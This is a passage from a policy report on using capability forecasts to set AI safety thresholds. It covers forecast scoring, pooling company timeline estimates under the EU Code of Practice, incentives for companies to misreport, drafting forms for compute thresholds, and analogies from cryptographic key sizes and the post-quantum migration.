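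A scenario is difficult to grade with the rules above because it has no probabilities. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote that scenario, explains that adding detail makes a story more useful to think through but less likely to come true. The scenario's overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. A committee that used its dates as a forecast would therefore have had roughly one person's median, with no 10th percentile.

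On time horizons, the scenario still looks too fast for the end of 2026. A central trajectory at its speed reaches a horizon of about three working weeks at 80% success by then, while METR's recent results show about one week at 50% success. But the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, has also underestimated progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that agentic coding had advanced faster than expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The team's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened its timelines slightly again, after they had lengthened during 2025.

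Metaculus's median date for general AI has moved later too, from about 2031 at the end of 2024 to about 2033 in early 2026. Some movement is normal, because each month without the event rules out the earliest dates. If forecasters think the event is equally likely in every month until it happens, the median date moves one month later each month. The Metaculus date moved about two years in little more than one, so forecasters had become more sceptical. Nobody can yet say which date was closer.

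These errors aren't all in the same direction, so a committee shouldn't move every forecast earlier by the same amount. For a threshold defined by a benchmark score, the record is a reason to distrust late 10th-percentile dates and to leave a safety margin. The record doesn't clearly show which way to adjust forecasts for thresholds defined by effects outside the laboratory.

### Questions that resolve too late to score

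A committee drafting a standard in 2027 can't wait until 2035 to learn which forecasts about a major cyberattack were right. It can use several kinds of other evidence that are available sooner, though none of them measures accuracy on the question itself.

An early forecast can be checked before the outcome is known by scoring it against a later, better-informed forecast. The 2022 tournament asked for forecasts of benchmark scores in 2024 and 2030, so in 2023 Steinhardt used Metaculus's latest forecast in place of the unknown 2024 result. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. For the experts' 95th percentile, the chances were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. If the tournament forecasts had been sound, all four figures should have been near 5%. The comparison suggested that both groups' forecasts were too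 low, the superforecasters' more so, and the later results confirmed this.

Near-term indicators are events that will resolve soon and to which rival views assign different probabilities. Suppose people who expect a major attack by 2035 give 60% to some event in 2028, and people who don't expect an attack give it 20%. If the event happens, the odds in favour of the first view triple, and a committee that began at 50% would move to 75%. If it doesn't happen, the odds halve, and the committee would move to 33%. For AI research, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey collected predictions from eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to establish how to interpret test results and where the experts disagree most.

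An indicator used to check a long-range forecast has to be relevant to the long-range question, because general forecasting skill doesn't establish whether the forecast is right. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including some on AI's economic effects, and researchers can then check whether accuracy over eight years is more informative.

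Forecasts can be checked for consistency before the outcome is known. The probability of crossing a threshold by 2030 can't exceed the probability of crossing it by 2035, and an event can't be less likely than that event and another both happening. Other inconsistencies take some arithmetic to find. Suppose a panel gives a 10% chance of a crossing by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance in each later year if none has happened yet. The chance of no crossing by the end of 2031 is then 0.9 × 0.7³, or 31%, which makes the chance of a crossing 69%. If the panel separately puts that chance at 50%, at least one of its answers is wrong.

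Real forecasts fail such checks. In the 2025 survey, some respondents predicted scores above 1.82 on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems, though Epoch AI calculates that this is roughly the highest score possible. AI Impacts' dates for automating every task and every occupation are also inconsistent, because they are 56 years apart. But consistent forecasts can still be wrong. The median forecasts for MATH rose smoothly from year to year, yet they missed the first result by almost 38 points.

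Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to answer carefully even when the outcome is far off. The organiser sets up two panels that don't communicate and asks each member to predict the other panel's median forecast. The organiser can score these predictions as soon as both panels finish. If the other panel's median is 8%, a member who predicted 10% misses by two percentage points, and one who predicted 30% misses by 22. Each member knows only that the other panel is also trying to be accurate, so the best prediction is usually the member's own most careful estimate of the outcome's probability.

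The method fails when most forecasters share an error and only a few recognise it. In 2021, someone who foresaw a MATH score of 50% would have expected another panel to say about 13%, and would have scored best by giving the panel's answer instead of their own. A committee should therefore ask each member for both a personal forecast and a prediction of the other panel's median, and read the reasons of anyone whose two numbers are far apart. It should also label the two numbers clearly, to avoid the kind of misreading that LEAP's organisers had to correct.

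## How forecasters, AI researchers and standards developers can work together

AI companies know things about their next models that outside forecasters don't, such as how much compute a training run will use and how an unreleased model performs on internal tests. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice already asks companies to make forecasts based on some of this knowledge. A standards committee could also use these forecasts, but someone would first need to address the companies' incentives, secrecy and differing definitions.

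### The Code's timeline estimates

A company that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter writes a framework describing how it manages systemic risks. For each risk that the company divides into tiers, Measure 1.1 requires it to estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's website, the estimate may be a time range or a probability distribution. The company must justify the estimate and state the underlying assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate may also take into account aggregate forecasts, surveys and other estimates produced with other providers.

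Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, so there is always a next tier to forecast. The estimate also covers the company's unreleased models, which a trend based on release dates leaves out.

Allowing a time range is a weakness. "Between six and eighteen months" could mean 50% confidence or 99%, so a committee can't read a 10th percentile from it and nobody can score it properly.

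Companies also gather evidence for the estimates under two other measures. Under Measure 3.1, they collect information that doesn't depend on any one model. The suggested methods include expert panels, studies of competitors' models, and forecasts of algorithmic efficiency, compute, data and energy use. Under Measure 3.5, they are asked to make their best efforts to collect information relevant to the timelines while monitoring released models. For example, users may get a model to do harder tasks than the company's testers managed, which would mean the next tier is closer than the company thought.

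Measure 7.3 provides a way to check the result. In its report on each model, a company describes the techniques it intends to use over the next six months and how its future models may differ in capability. If it expects a large improvement in that time but forecasts that it will take three years to reach the next tier, the authority can ask it to explain the difference.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the full framework within five business days of the company confirming it. Outsiders may see much less. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that follow the Code, has a section for timeline estimates but commits the company to publishing only summaries. Companies do publish related documents, and Samadi's *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* describes Anthropic's safety roadmaps and recurring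 risk reports, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. A committee can use such a document as a forecast only where it gives a tier, a date and a probability.

### The proposal to pool estimates

The AI Office chairs a taskforce where the signatories discuss how to apply the Code. Its third meeting, on 27 March 2026, covered forecasting, which the Forecasting Research Institute introduced. One idea was that companies would answer the same questions twice a year and an organiser would pool the answers anonymously. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the aim was to give companies an industry-wide view they could use in their risk assessments, and that further work would refine the methods.

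Participants also asked how often to collect forecasts and how the exercise would relate to compliance. The taskforce met again on 17 July. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* covers monitoring after release, copyright and competition between developers, but mentions no decision on forecasts.

The Code's timetable and recent growth rates suggest that companies should revise their estimates more than once a year. The Code requires companies to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and generally to update the report on their most capable model every six. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR's November results imply, they grow about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year. OpenAI's cyber rating went from "High" to "Critical" in about seven months, so a company that revised its estimate once a year could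 miss a tier.

Companies should also update their estimates after important changes, because even twice a year is slow. METR's template has a company run a quick evaluation each time a model's effective compute doubles. That is about every three months if effective compute grows 14-fold a year, as in the earlier example. Companies could revise their estimates at the same points, and the organiser could collect the latest figures twice a year.

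The Code lets companies take an aggregate into account, but each company still needs its own estimate to comply. The AI Office can't use an industry average to determine when one company will pass its own next tier. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the AI Office may issue guidance to clarify concepts, so it could settle the format of these estimates without amending the Code. A one-page template with fields for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles would remove much of the ambiguity.

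### Why a company might misstate its date

Under Measure 4.2, a company must act if it can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable. METR's template also requires strong protection against theft before a company develops a model at its example cyber tier. Forecasting an early date therefore brings forward expensive work, which gives a company a reason to report a later one. Some companies may have the opposite motive, since an early date can impress investors or support a call for rules that would burden competitors. A company that only wants to avoid being wrong is safest reporting a very wide range of dates.

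Scoring a company's estimates is a weak check on their honesty. If a company reports p when it believes q, its expected Brier score is (p − q)² worse than if it had reported q. A company that believes the probability is 40% but reports 25% therefore worsens its expected score by only 0.0225. An outsider would need roughly 55 similar, independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that understatement, and no company will cross that many tiers.

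Small understatements are almost free, because the penalty grows with the square of the error. Suppose each point of understatement is worth a fixed amount g to the company, and an understatement of d points costs it k × d² through the score. The company does best when

d = g / (2k).

Doubling the score's importance halves the understatement but doesn't eliminate it, so the AI Office also needs to reduce g, the benefit of misreporting.

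One way to encourage honest forecasts is to avoid making a company's duties depend on its own forecast. If a company must prepare safeguards once it predicts that its model will cross a capability threshold within a year, it can postpone the duty by changing its prediction. A trigger based on a lower capability level that an outsider can test, or on a date from an independent panel, is harder to manipulate. The AI Office should also not punish an honest estimate that turns out wrong. The Code's recitals already help, since they state that the AI Office will treat information about future developments as subject to change.

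Within the company, the estimate should come from the team of the executive who supports and monitors risk management, including the risk assessments, because that team has less to gain from a convenient date. The European Commission's October report on responsibility for risk concentrates on Measure 8.1, which distinguishes this role from oversight, ownership and assurance. Ownership belongs to executives such as the head of research or product, and the monitoring executive must not also run research or product development. The monitoring team will need the research head's training plans to make a good estimate. Internal auditors could then compare old estimates with what happened.

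Companies could also forecast each other's crossing dates. Suppose a company forecasts its own crossing in month 30, but its four competitors forecast it in month 14. The competitors know less about its plans and may want to make it look dangerous, so their forecasts don't prove that it misreported. But the AI Office would have good grounds to ask the company for an explanation.

The AI Office now has the legal means to request information from providers, and it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which an employee could use to report that a date in the company's internal plans is much earlier than the one in its framework.

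Pooled forecasts could create a new incentive problem through "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company relax its own limits when a competitor deploys a potentially unsafe system. In July the AI Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, and Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the office attached strict conditions on evidence and procedure. If the pooled forecast is that some competitor will probably cross a threshold within months, a company might cite it as a reason to cross first. The pool's rules should state that such a forecast is not evidence that a competitor has crossed the threshold.

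### Sharing estimates without sharing plans

A company that forecasts when it will have a more capable model may reveal when it plans to launch a product. Companies want to keep such plans secret, and competition law limits what competitors may tell each other about them. An independent organiser can reduce the problem by collecting the forecasts and showing companies only the pooled result. It can also ask about a capability level instead of a named product.

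Anonymous averages can still reveal individual answers. With two participants, each can work out the other's answer from the average and its own. In a larger group, a change in membership can reveal an answer. Suppose five companies give an average probability of 20%, a sixth joins and the average rises to 25%. If the first five haven't changed their answers, the sixth must have said 50%, because 6 × 25 − 5 × 20 = 50. An organiser should therefore set a minimum number of participants, round the results, and avoid publishing a new average when only one company has joined or left.

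The AI Office already receives the companies' frameworks, so the companies don't need to share anything with each other. The Office could combine their estimates and publish only the result, while the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect the rest. However, companies may be less frank with an authority that can fine them than they would be in an anonymous survey.

Running both systems would help check whether companies report honestly. The organiser would ask for the same quantiles, on the same capability level, as the companies give the AI Office. If the anonymous answers were consistently earlier, companies would probably be filing later dates than they believe, and the AI Office could tighten its questions to all of them without knowing which ones were responsible.

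Secrecy will still limit what outsiders can learn from the reasons behind a forecast, as it did when Anthropic redacted parts of METR's study. A standards committee should expect companies to give probabilities with only general explanations, and should rely more on forecasters who can publish their reasoning.

### Companies with different tiers

Under Measure 1.1, each company estimates when it will reach its own next tier, so the estimates are for different events. Suppose a trailing company expects to reach its second tier in four months, and a leading company expects to reach its fifth in 16 months. The average of ten months doesn't predict when either event will happen. A reader might also wrongly conclude that the trailing company is closer to danger.

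The pool needs at least one question about a shared level. For cyberattacks, this could be modeled on a tier in METR's template, which a system reaches when it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Each company could keep its own tiers, say where the shared level falls among them, and forecast when one of its models will reach it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares companies' frameworks with the Code's measures, and would be a starting point for comparing their tiers with the shared level.

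The definition needs more detail, such as a token budget, before anyone forecasts with it. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3-Codex would fall below an eight-hour tier with the smaller token budget and above it with the larger one. Companies that assumed different budgets could give dates many months apart even if they agreed about the technology. A committee starting now would probably need a tier higher than eight hours, since this model came out in February 2026.

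### The first company to cross

A standards committee usually wants to know when the first model will cross a threshold, and an average of the companies' own forecasts doesn't answer that. Suppose three companies put the chance that they will cross within two years at 5%, 20% and 50%. The mean is 25%. If the three outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one company crosses is

1 − (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50) = 62%.

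In the previous example, these percentages were three people's opinions about one event, so averaging them was reasonable. Here they apply to three separate events, any of which would matter to the committee.

Independence is unlikely, because the companies use similar methods and chips and hire from the same small group of researchers. If the second company crossed only when the third did, and the first only when both did, the chance of at least one crossing would be 50%. If no two companies could both cross, it would be 75%. The true figure is between these two, so the average of 25% is at most half of it.

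An organiser can estimate how much the companies' outcomes depend on each other by asking for forecasts under two scenarios, such as fast and slow progress. In this invented example, the two scenarios are equally likely, and the companies' outcomes are independent within each.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 10% | 35% | 80% | 88% |
| Slow progress | 0% | 5% | 20% | 24% |
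| **Overall** | **5%** | **20%** | **50%** | **56%** |

The same problem affects dates. If five companies each give a 10% chance of crossing by month 12, and their outcomes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will have crossed by then. The chance of at least one crossing reaches 10%, which marks the 10th percentile for the first crossing, when each company's own chance is about 2%. An organiser that collects nothing below each company's 10th percentile would have to guess the earlier dates, which matter most, so it should also ask for the 2nd percentile.

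A pool of signatories would also leave out some of the main developers of open-weight models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

A committee can fill this gap by asking every participant and an outside panel when any developer in the world will first have a model at the shared level. The committee then also doesn't need to combine separate forecasts. The answers should be no later than the date calculated from the companies' own estimates. If any are later, the organiser should ask why.

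Other commitments may eventually provide more information. Ten companies agreed in the "Paris call for AI safety and security" to provide early warnings, disclose their models' capabilities and develop common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. But Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments haven't signed, and it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises.

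### A working cycle

Even with better estimates from companies, a committee still has to connect them to its own decision. The following cycle shows how the committee in the earlier example could do this. That committee is writing a cyber threshold. It needs 30 months for a full standard but could issue an interim specification in 10, and it has to decide whether to start on the interim specification.

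1. **The committee names its decision.** It writes down the options and the answer that would change its mind. Here, it will start the interim specification if the chance that any developer crosses the threshold within 30 months is above 10%.
2. **Researchers define the measurement.** They choose the tasks, the token budget, the human times and the treatment of cheating. They then run the test on several existing models, including older ones, to give forecasters a starting level and a trend. If no adequate test exists, they tell the committee before anyone spends time on forecasts.
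3. **Forecasters write the question and answer it.** They try the wording on a few people first, to find out whether everyone reads it the same way. A panel of specialists and generalists then gives quantiles and reasons, and the organiser adds the companies' pooled answers as a separate line.
4. **An independent party resolves and scores the forecasts.** It keeps the original wording, decides disputed cases and publishes the scores. It should have no stake in the threshold and should not be one of the forecasters.
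5. **The committee records what it used.** The record gives the forecast, its date, the quantile the committee chose and how it weighed acting early against acting late. If the committee departed from the forecast, it says why.

A later committee can use the record to find the cause of a bad threshold. If models crossed the threshold in month 12 and the panel had given that a 2% chance, the forecast was probably the cause. If the panel had given it a 40% chance and the committee waited anyway, better forecasting would not have helped.

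Errors are most likely where one group hands work to the next. For instance, a committee might ask about attacks on company networks and receive a forecast about security puzzles because researchers had a good test for those. SaferAI's experts disagreed sharply about how much one can learn about real attacks from such puzzles. Before the forecasters begin, the committee should confirm that it would act on the answer to the final question. If it wouldn't, the researchers have to revise the measurement.

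Committee members should generally not be among the forecasters. Someone who wants a strict threshold has a reason to predict that AI will cross it early, just as a company may have a reason to predict a later date. Members can still explain the decision and challenge the panel's reasons after the forecasts are submitted.

Although European standards are drafted confidentially, a committee can still publish a question about when models will reach a capability level without publishing the clause it is considering. Outsiders could then see which forecast the threshold is based on.

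The first round will take the longest because researchers have to build or adapt a test. Later rounds can reuse the test and the question. LEAP's surveys typically take its experts less than an hour, so the panel's time is a small part of the work, and a committee could run a new round every six months.

### Who could do each job

Safety institutes are well placed to define and run the shared test because they can handle dangerous tasks that a public benchmark couldn't include, and they already compare methods. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) lists ten members of their international network, including the EU, the UK, the US, Japan and Kenya. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests of AI agents in the network's third joint exercise (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). A measurement that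 several governments accept would also let European and American committees use the same forecasts.

Independent evaluators could establish whether a model has crossed a threshold, even if the model is unreleased. To do this, they need access to the company's systems, and they must be able to report an unwelcome result to whoever resolves the forecasting question. The AI Office has held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence, and the European Commission has asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations in its *Call for participants*. An evaluator who depends on a developer for future contracts shouldn't make the final decision on whether that developer's model has crossed the threshold.

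The expert pool of the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service, could translate between companies' tiers and the shared level. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the JRC convened international experts to work on methods for classifying general-purpose models. The Commission's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025) presents six resulting studies on compute, capabilities and risks, and says the work informed the Commission's guidelines for providers. This work is close to what step 2 requires, although the Commission might have to reconvene the pool.

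The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter proposed a foresight unit that could connect these groups, staffed by people with a strong record of technical work on frontier AI. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, they warned that AI Office staff were too busy with urgent deadlines for anyone to follow frontier developments and consider what they meant for the office's work. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, but Mätzler describes that role as supporting model testing and evaluation.

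A foresight unit could read the companies' confidential estimates, calculate the chance that a model will cross a threshold for the first time, and call for a new round of forecasts when a model does unexpectedly well. It could also tell standards committees which questions other bodies have already asked. It would need forecasters as well as engineers, because technical knowledge alone did not make the experts in earlier forecasting tournaments accurate.

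The unit should not run the anonymous pool or score the forecasts. Companies might not believe that their answers were anonymous, because the unit would belong to the authority that enforces the AI Act. The unit would also be scoring its own predictions. An outside organisation with experience of forecasting panels could do both jobs, provided it doesn't enter forecasts of its own. Public money would be the safest funding for it, since the companies have an interest in the results.

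## Writing a forecast into a threshold and revising it

A committee can write a forecast into a standard as a single number that stays fixed until the next revision, or as a rule that produces new numbers as models change. This choice determines how far off the threshold will be if the forecast is wrong.

### Five drafting forms

Suppose a committee wants a compute threshold as a first filter, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. The largest run is 10^27 operations when the standard takes effect, so the threshold starts at 10^26. The committee expects the largest run to double every six months, which is fourfold growth a year. It has five ways to write the threshold:

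- A fixed value stays at 10^26 until the committee revises the standard.
- A schedule lists a value for each date, in this case rising fourfold a year.
- An index raises the value in line with measured growth in the largest run, here using data that are six months old.
- A relative value is always a tenth of the largest run so far.
- A triggered review leaves the value at 10^26 until the largest run is 100 times the threshold. A review then takes six months and resets the threshold to a tenth of the largest run.

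The committee wants the largest run to be ten times the threshold. The table shows the multiple after three years if the largest run doubles every 12, 6 or 3 months.

| Drafting form | Growth half as fast | Growth as expected | Growth twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | 80 | 640 | 41,000 |
| Schedule | 1.25 | 10 | 640 |
| Index | 14 | 20 | 40 |
| Relative value | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Triggered review | 80 | 32 | 26 |

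Setting a fixed value requires a forecast of growth over the standard's whole life, including the time a revision takes. Even an accurate forecast doesn't prevent the drift. If the committee started at 8 × 10^26, the threshold would be right halfway through the three years, but it would cover little except the largest run at first, and the largest run would still be 80 times the threshold at the end. The compute thresholds in the EU, California and New York are all fixed values.

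With a schedule, developers know years ahead which thresholds will apply to them. But a schedule requires a growth forecast for every year, and the errors compound. If growth is half as fast as expected, the threshold rises above the largest training run after 40 months and covers no models. A committee that considers missing a dangerous model worse than examining a harmless one should base its schedule on the slow end of the forecast.

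A committee that uses an index doesn't have to forecast growth, but it still has to forecast whether anyone will be able to measure that growth. In September 2026 the largest run that Epoch AI knew of was about a twelfth of the size that past growth implied. Two committees with the same data would set thresholds that differed by a factor of about twelve if one used the largest known run and the other used the trend.

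A relative threshold depends on the same data and changes immediately with each new run. If one company trains a model with ten times the compute of any before it, the threshold rises tenfold and most competitors' models fall below it. The committee therefore has to forecast how concentrated the industry will be.

The wording of a relative threshold also affects which systems it covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines the frontier as systems at most a year behind the best, and acknowledges that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope. If compute grows fourfold a year, as expected, a one-year rule applied to compute would cover models within a factor of four of the largest. The factor would be two if growth were half as fast and 16 if it were twice as fast.

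A triggered review requires a forecast of growth during the review. When the new value takes effect, the largest run is 200 times the old threshold if growth is as expected, and 400 times if growth is twice as fast. If the revision took four years, the period the Commission wants for a European standard, the largest run would be 25,600 times the old threshold at the expected growth rate. A triggered review therefore works only if a body can change the threshold without reopening the whole standard.

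### When a threshold should not follow the frontier

A filter meant to pick out the leading models can rise with the largest training run, but a threshold that marks a dangerous capability should not, because the capability remains dangerous even when newer models exceed it.

If better algorithms make compute 2.8 times as effective each year, as in the earlier estimate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 4.6 × 10^24 in three years. By then, a threshold that followed the frontier would have risen to 6.4 × 10^27, about 1,400 times the compute needed for that capability. A committee that wants both a filter and a danger level therefore needs two thresholds, with the danger level defined by a capability test.

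When a threshold is a fixed capability level, the rate of growth affects when models reach it but not where it should be set. If the median forecast is that models will reach the level in 24 months, growth twice as fast would shorten that to 12 months, and growth half as fast would lengthen it to 48. A standard with this kind of threshold therefore uses the forecast to set the dates on which safeguards apply.

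### Key lengths calculated by year

Cryptography offers a well-documented example of a schedule. In 2001 Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, recommended minimum key lengths for years up to 2050. A key is the secret number that unlocks encrypted data. An attacker who tries every key of b bits needs about 2^(b − 1) attempts, so each extra bit doubles the work. Lenstra and Verheul made four assumptions about ordinary ciphers, in which the sender and the receiver share a key:

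- The Data Encryption Standard (DES), introduced in 1977 with a 56-bit key, was secure enough for business until 1982.
- The computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months.
- Attackers' budgets double every ten years.
- Nobody finds a faster attack than trying every key.

The minimum length for year y is then

56 + (y − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10) bits.

The required key length rises by about three bits every four years, to 86 bits in 2020, 90 in 2026 and 109 in 2050. For RSA, which uses a public key and a private one, Lenstra and Verheul also assumed that mathematical progress would halve the computation needed for an attack every 18 months. The resulting RSA key lengths are 1,881 bits for 2020 and 2,493 for 2030.

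"Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes" checked its growth assumption against designs for machines that break DES keys. A 1980 design would have cost $50 million and taken two days to break a key. Scaling it down to $1 million and allowing for 13 years of growth gave about six hours, close to the 3.5 hours estimated in a detailed 1993 design. The same extrapolation to 1998 gave 4.6 hours for a $130,000 machine, but the machine actually built took 112 hours.

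Because the assumptions are separate, a reader who rejects one can replace it and keep the rest. For example, a company that had trusted DES until 1995 would need 64 bits in 2005 instead of 74. Lenstra and Verheul gave a value for every year up to 2030 because they expected some users to interpolate wrongly if the table skipped years. They agreed that the yearly values looked falsely precise.

Where they were unsure, they usually underestimated the work an attack would take, so that most errors would make keys too long. They also assumed that secret work was years ahead of published work. They report that after Mike Wiener presented the 1993 machine he had designed at a conference, someone offered him a similar one, already five years old, at 85% of the cost. A committee that relies on the release dates of AI models faces the same problem, because companies may have more capable models that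 they have not released.

Lenstra and Verheul's schedule remains close to current official figures. For 2030, it gives 93 bits for ordinary ciphers and 2,493 bits for RSA. NIST's minimums for use until 2030 are 112 and 2,048 bits (Giry, 2020, *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*), so NIST is stricter on ordinary ciphers and more lenient on RSA.

### Retirement dates for a threat that has not arrived

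Lenstra and Verheul left quantum computers out because it was unclear whether anyone could build them. A large enough one would break RSA and the other public-key methods in their schedule, so users would have to replace the methods rather than lengthen the keys.

On 27 October 2026, NIST finalised a timetable for retiring encryption methods that are vulnerable to quantum computers. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, NIST will "deprecate" these methods after 2030, meaning that organisations can still use them at their own risk, and disallow them after 2035. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can break them, but Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) notes that organisations would have little time to respond if they waited for one.

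Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, the draft of NIST's report, express the argument as an inequality known as Mosca's theorem. Let X be the number of years that data must stay secret, Y the number of years the migration takes, and Z the number of years until a quantum computer can break the encryption. An organisation has to start migrating before

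X + Y > Z,

because attackers can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later. Moving from a new cryptographic standard to full use has historically taken 10 to 20 years. If the migration takes ten years and medical records must stay secret for 15, a hospital has to start 25 years before the quantum computer arrives.

Digital signatures, which prove who issued a message or a software update, need less lead time. A signature used to log in needs to be secure only when it is used, so X is zero. The deadlines for the most sensitive US federal systems are consistent with this difference. Agencies must replace the methods that establish secret keys by the end of 2030, and signatures by the end of 2031.

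The deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography have changed as replacement methods became available. A 2022 presidential memorandum set a goal of 2035 before NIST had published any post-quantum standards. In June 2026 an executive order brought the date forward for priority systems, and Vought (2026) explained in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* how agencies should carry out the order. FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* describes the new dates as a recalibration after NIST released its first standards in 2024. It also quotes a former chief information officer of the Department of Energy who considers 2031 far too late.

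NIST has also relaxed one date. It had planned to disallow public-key methods at its lowest security level, 112 bits, from 1 January 2031. Moody and colleagues proposed only deprecating them, so that organisations could keep using them while moving to quantum-resistant methods. Otherwise, some organisations might have had to migrate twice.

Moody and colleagues cite the 2022 memorandum for the 2035 date. Expert surveys can help check what that date implies. For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts when a quantum computer would be able to break current encryption. The average chance within ten years was 28% using the bottom of the ranges the experts chose and 49% using the top. A year earlier, the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) reported 19% to 34%.

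Under the quantile rule for choosing a date, 2035 is the best deadline only if being a month late is about 1.0 to 2.6 times as bad as being a month early. Few people responsible for government secrets would accept a ratio that low, particularly since attackers could already be collecting the data. The date is easier to defend as the earliest one that most organisations can meet.

The survey is a rough guide. In a commentary also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Ivezic (2026) points out that the number of respondents fell from 37 to 26 in two years and that the middle answer covered everything from 30% to 70%. Two or three people choosing a different answer could noticeably change the average. The experts also answered before several important results appeared. Theorists' estimates of the hardware needed had already fallen from 20 million quantum bits in 2019 to under a million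 in 2025. A fixed hardware threshold for quantum computers would therefore have gone out of date, much as a compute threshold does for AI.

### Export limits that ordinary products overtook

A fixed threshold can become outdated if nobody revises it in time, as happened with export controls on encryption. In December 1998 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, set limits on the encryption that companies could export without a licence. Lenstra and Verheul list these limits as 64 bits for mass-market products using ordinary ciphers, 56 bits for niche products and 512 bits for RSA. Participants in an Internet search had already found a 56-bit key in 1997, and researchers broke a 512-bit RSA key in 1999. 512-bit keys were still common on web servers outside the US after that.

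US export controls on supercomputers had a similar weakness. The government required a licence to export machines above a performance limit, and repeatedly raised the limit as ordinary machines exceeded it. Raising it made sense for a control on access, because withholding a machine achieves little once rivals can buy an equivalent elsewhere.

The EU's Code of Practice applies the same reasoning to the theft of AI models. It exempts a company from its security commitment for any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. This threshold is relative and rises as the best open-weight model improves. It suits protection against theft, because a thief would gain nothing that wasn't already public. It would be a poor test of whether a model is dangerous, since a capability can do more harm once it is public.

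### What carries over to AI

Separating assumptions is the part of the cryptographic method that transfers best to AI. A committee setting an AI threshold can list its growth rate, lead time, level of expected harm and allowance for error as separate entries, each with a date and a source. If growth turns out faster than forecast, a later committee can replace that entry and recalculate the threshold without reopening the others.

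NIST's stages for retiring cryptographic methods would also be useful in an AI standard. NIST allows some old methods for "legacy use", such as decrypting existing data, but not for protecting new data. An AI standard could similarly let companies cite an old test for models they have already released while requiring the new test for later ones.

Lenstra and Verheul could calculate how many operations it takes to break a cryptographic key, and everyone can agree on whether an attacker has succeeded. The same calculation cannot be done for AI risk because no formula converts a test score into a probability of harm. SaferAI's experts could not agree even on what solving a single security puzzle implied about real attacks.

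Cryptographers can also add a large safety margin with little effort. On Lenstra and Verheul's assumptions, a 128-bit key is long enough until about 2076. If computing power had grown twice as fast from 2001, the key would still be long enough until about 2041. Setting an AI threshold far below the point where danger is expected takes more work, because every extra model it covers needs assessments and perhaps safeguards.

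NIST now has a problem more like the one facing AI standards. Moody and colleagues explain that nobody can accurately predict the cost, speed and memory of future quantum computers, so NIST can't measure the strength of the new methods precisely. Instead, it uses five broad categories, each with a well-understood cipher or similar method as its minimum. An AI committee could likewise define a tier by a reference model, for example "at least as capable as model M at taking over a company network". Assessors could rerun M whenever the test changed, if its developer kept a copy available. They would still need a separate argument that the danger begins at M's level.

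### How large a safety margin should be

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must take account of uncertainty in three areas:

- the source of the risk, for example capability gains after the assessment;
- the assessment, for example weak elicitation or the "historical accuracy of similar assessments";
- the safeguards, which attackers may get around or switch off.

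The Code gives no formula, but a committee can build one from past forecast errors. Suppose it expects serious harm from models that score D on a test, and companies reassess their models every t years. The action level, S, has to be low enough that a model just below it will probably not reach D before the next assessment. With the S-curve used earlier, that means

ln(S / (1 − S)) = ln(D / (1 − D)) − k × g × t × r,

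where k is the steepness of the test, g is the expected yearly growth of the capability index and r is the allowance for forecast error.

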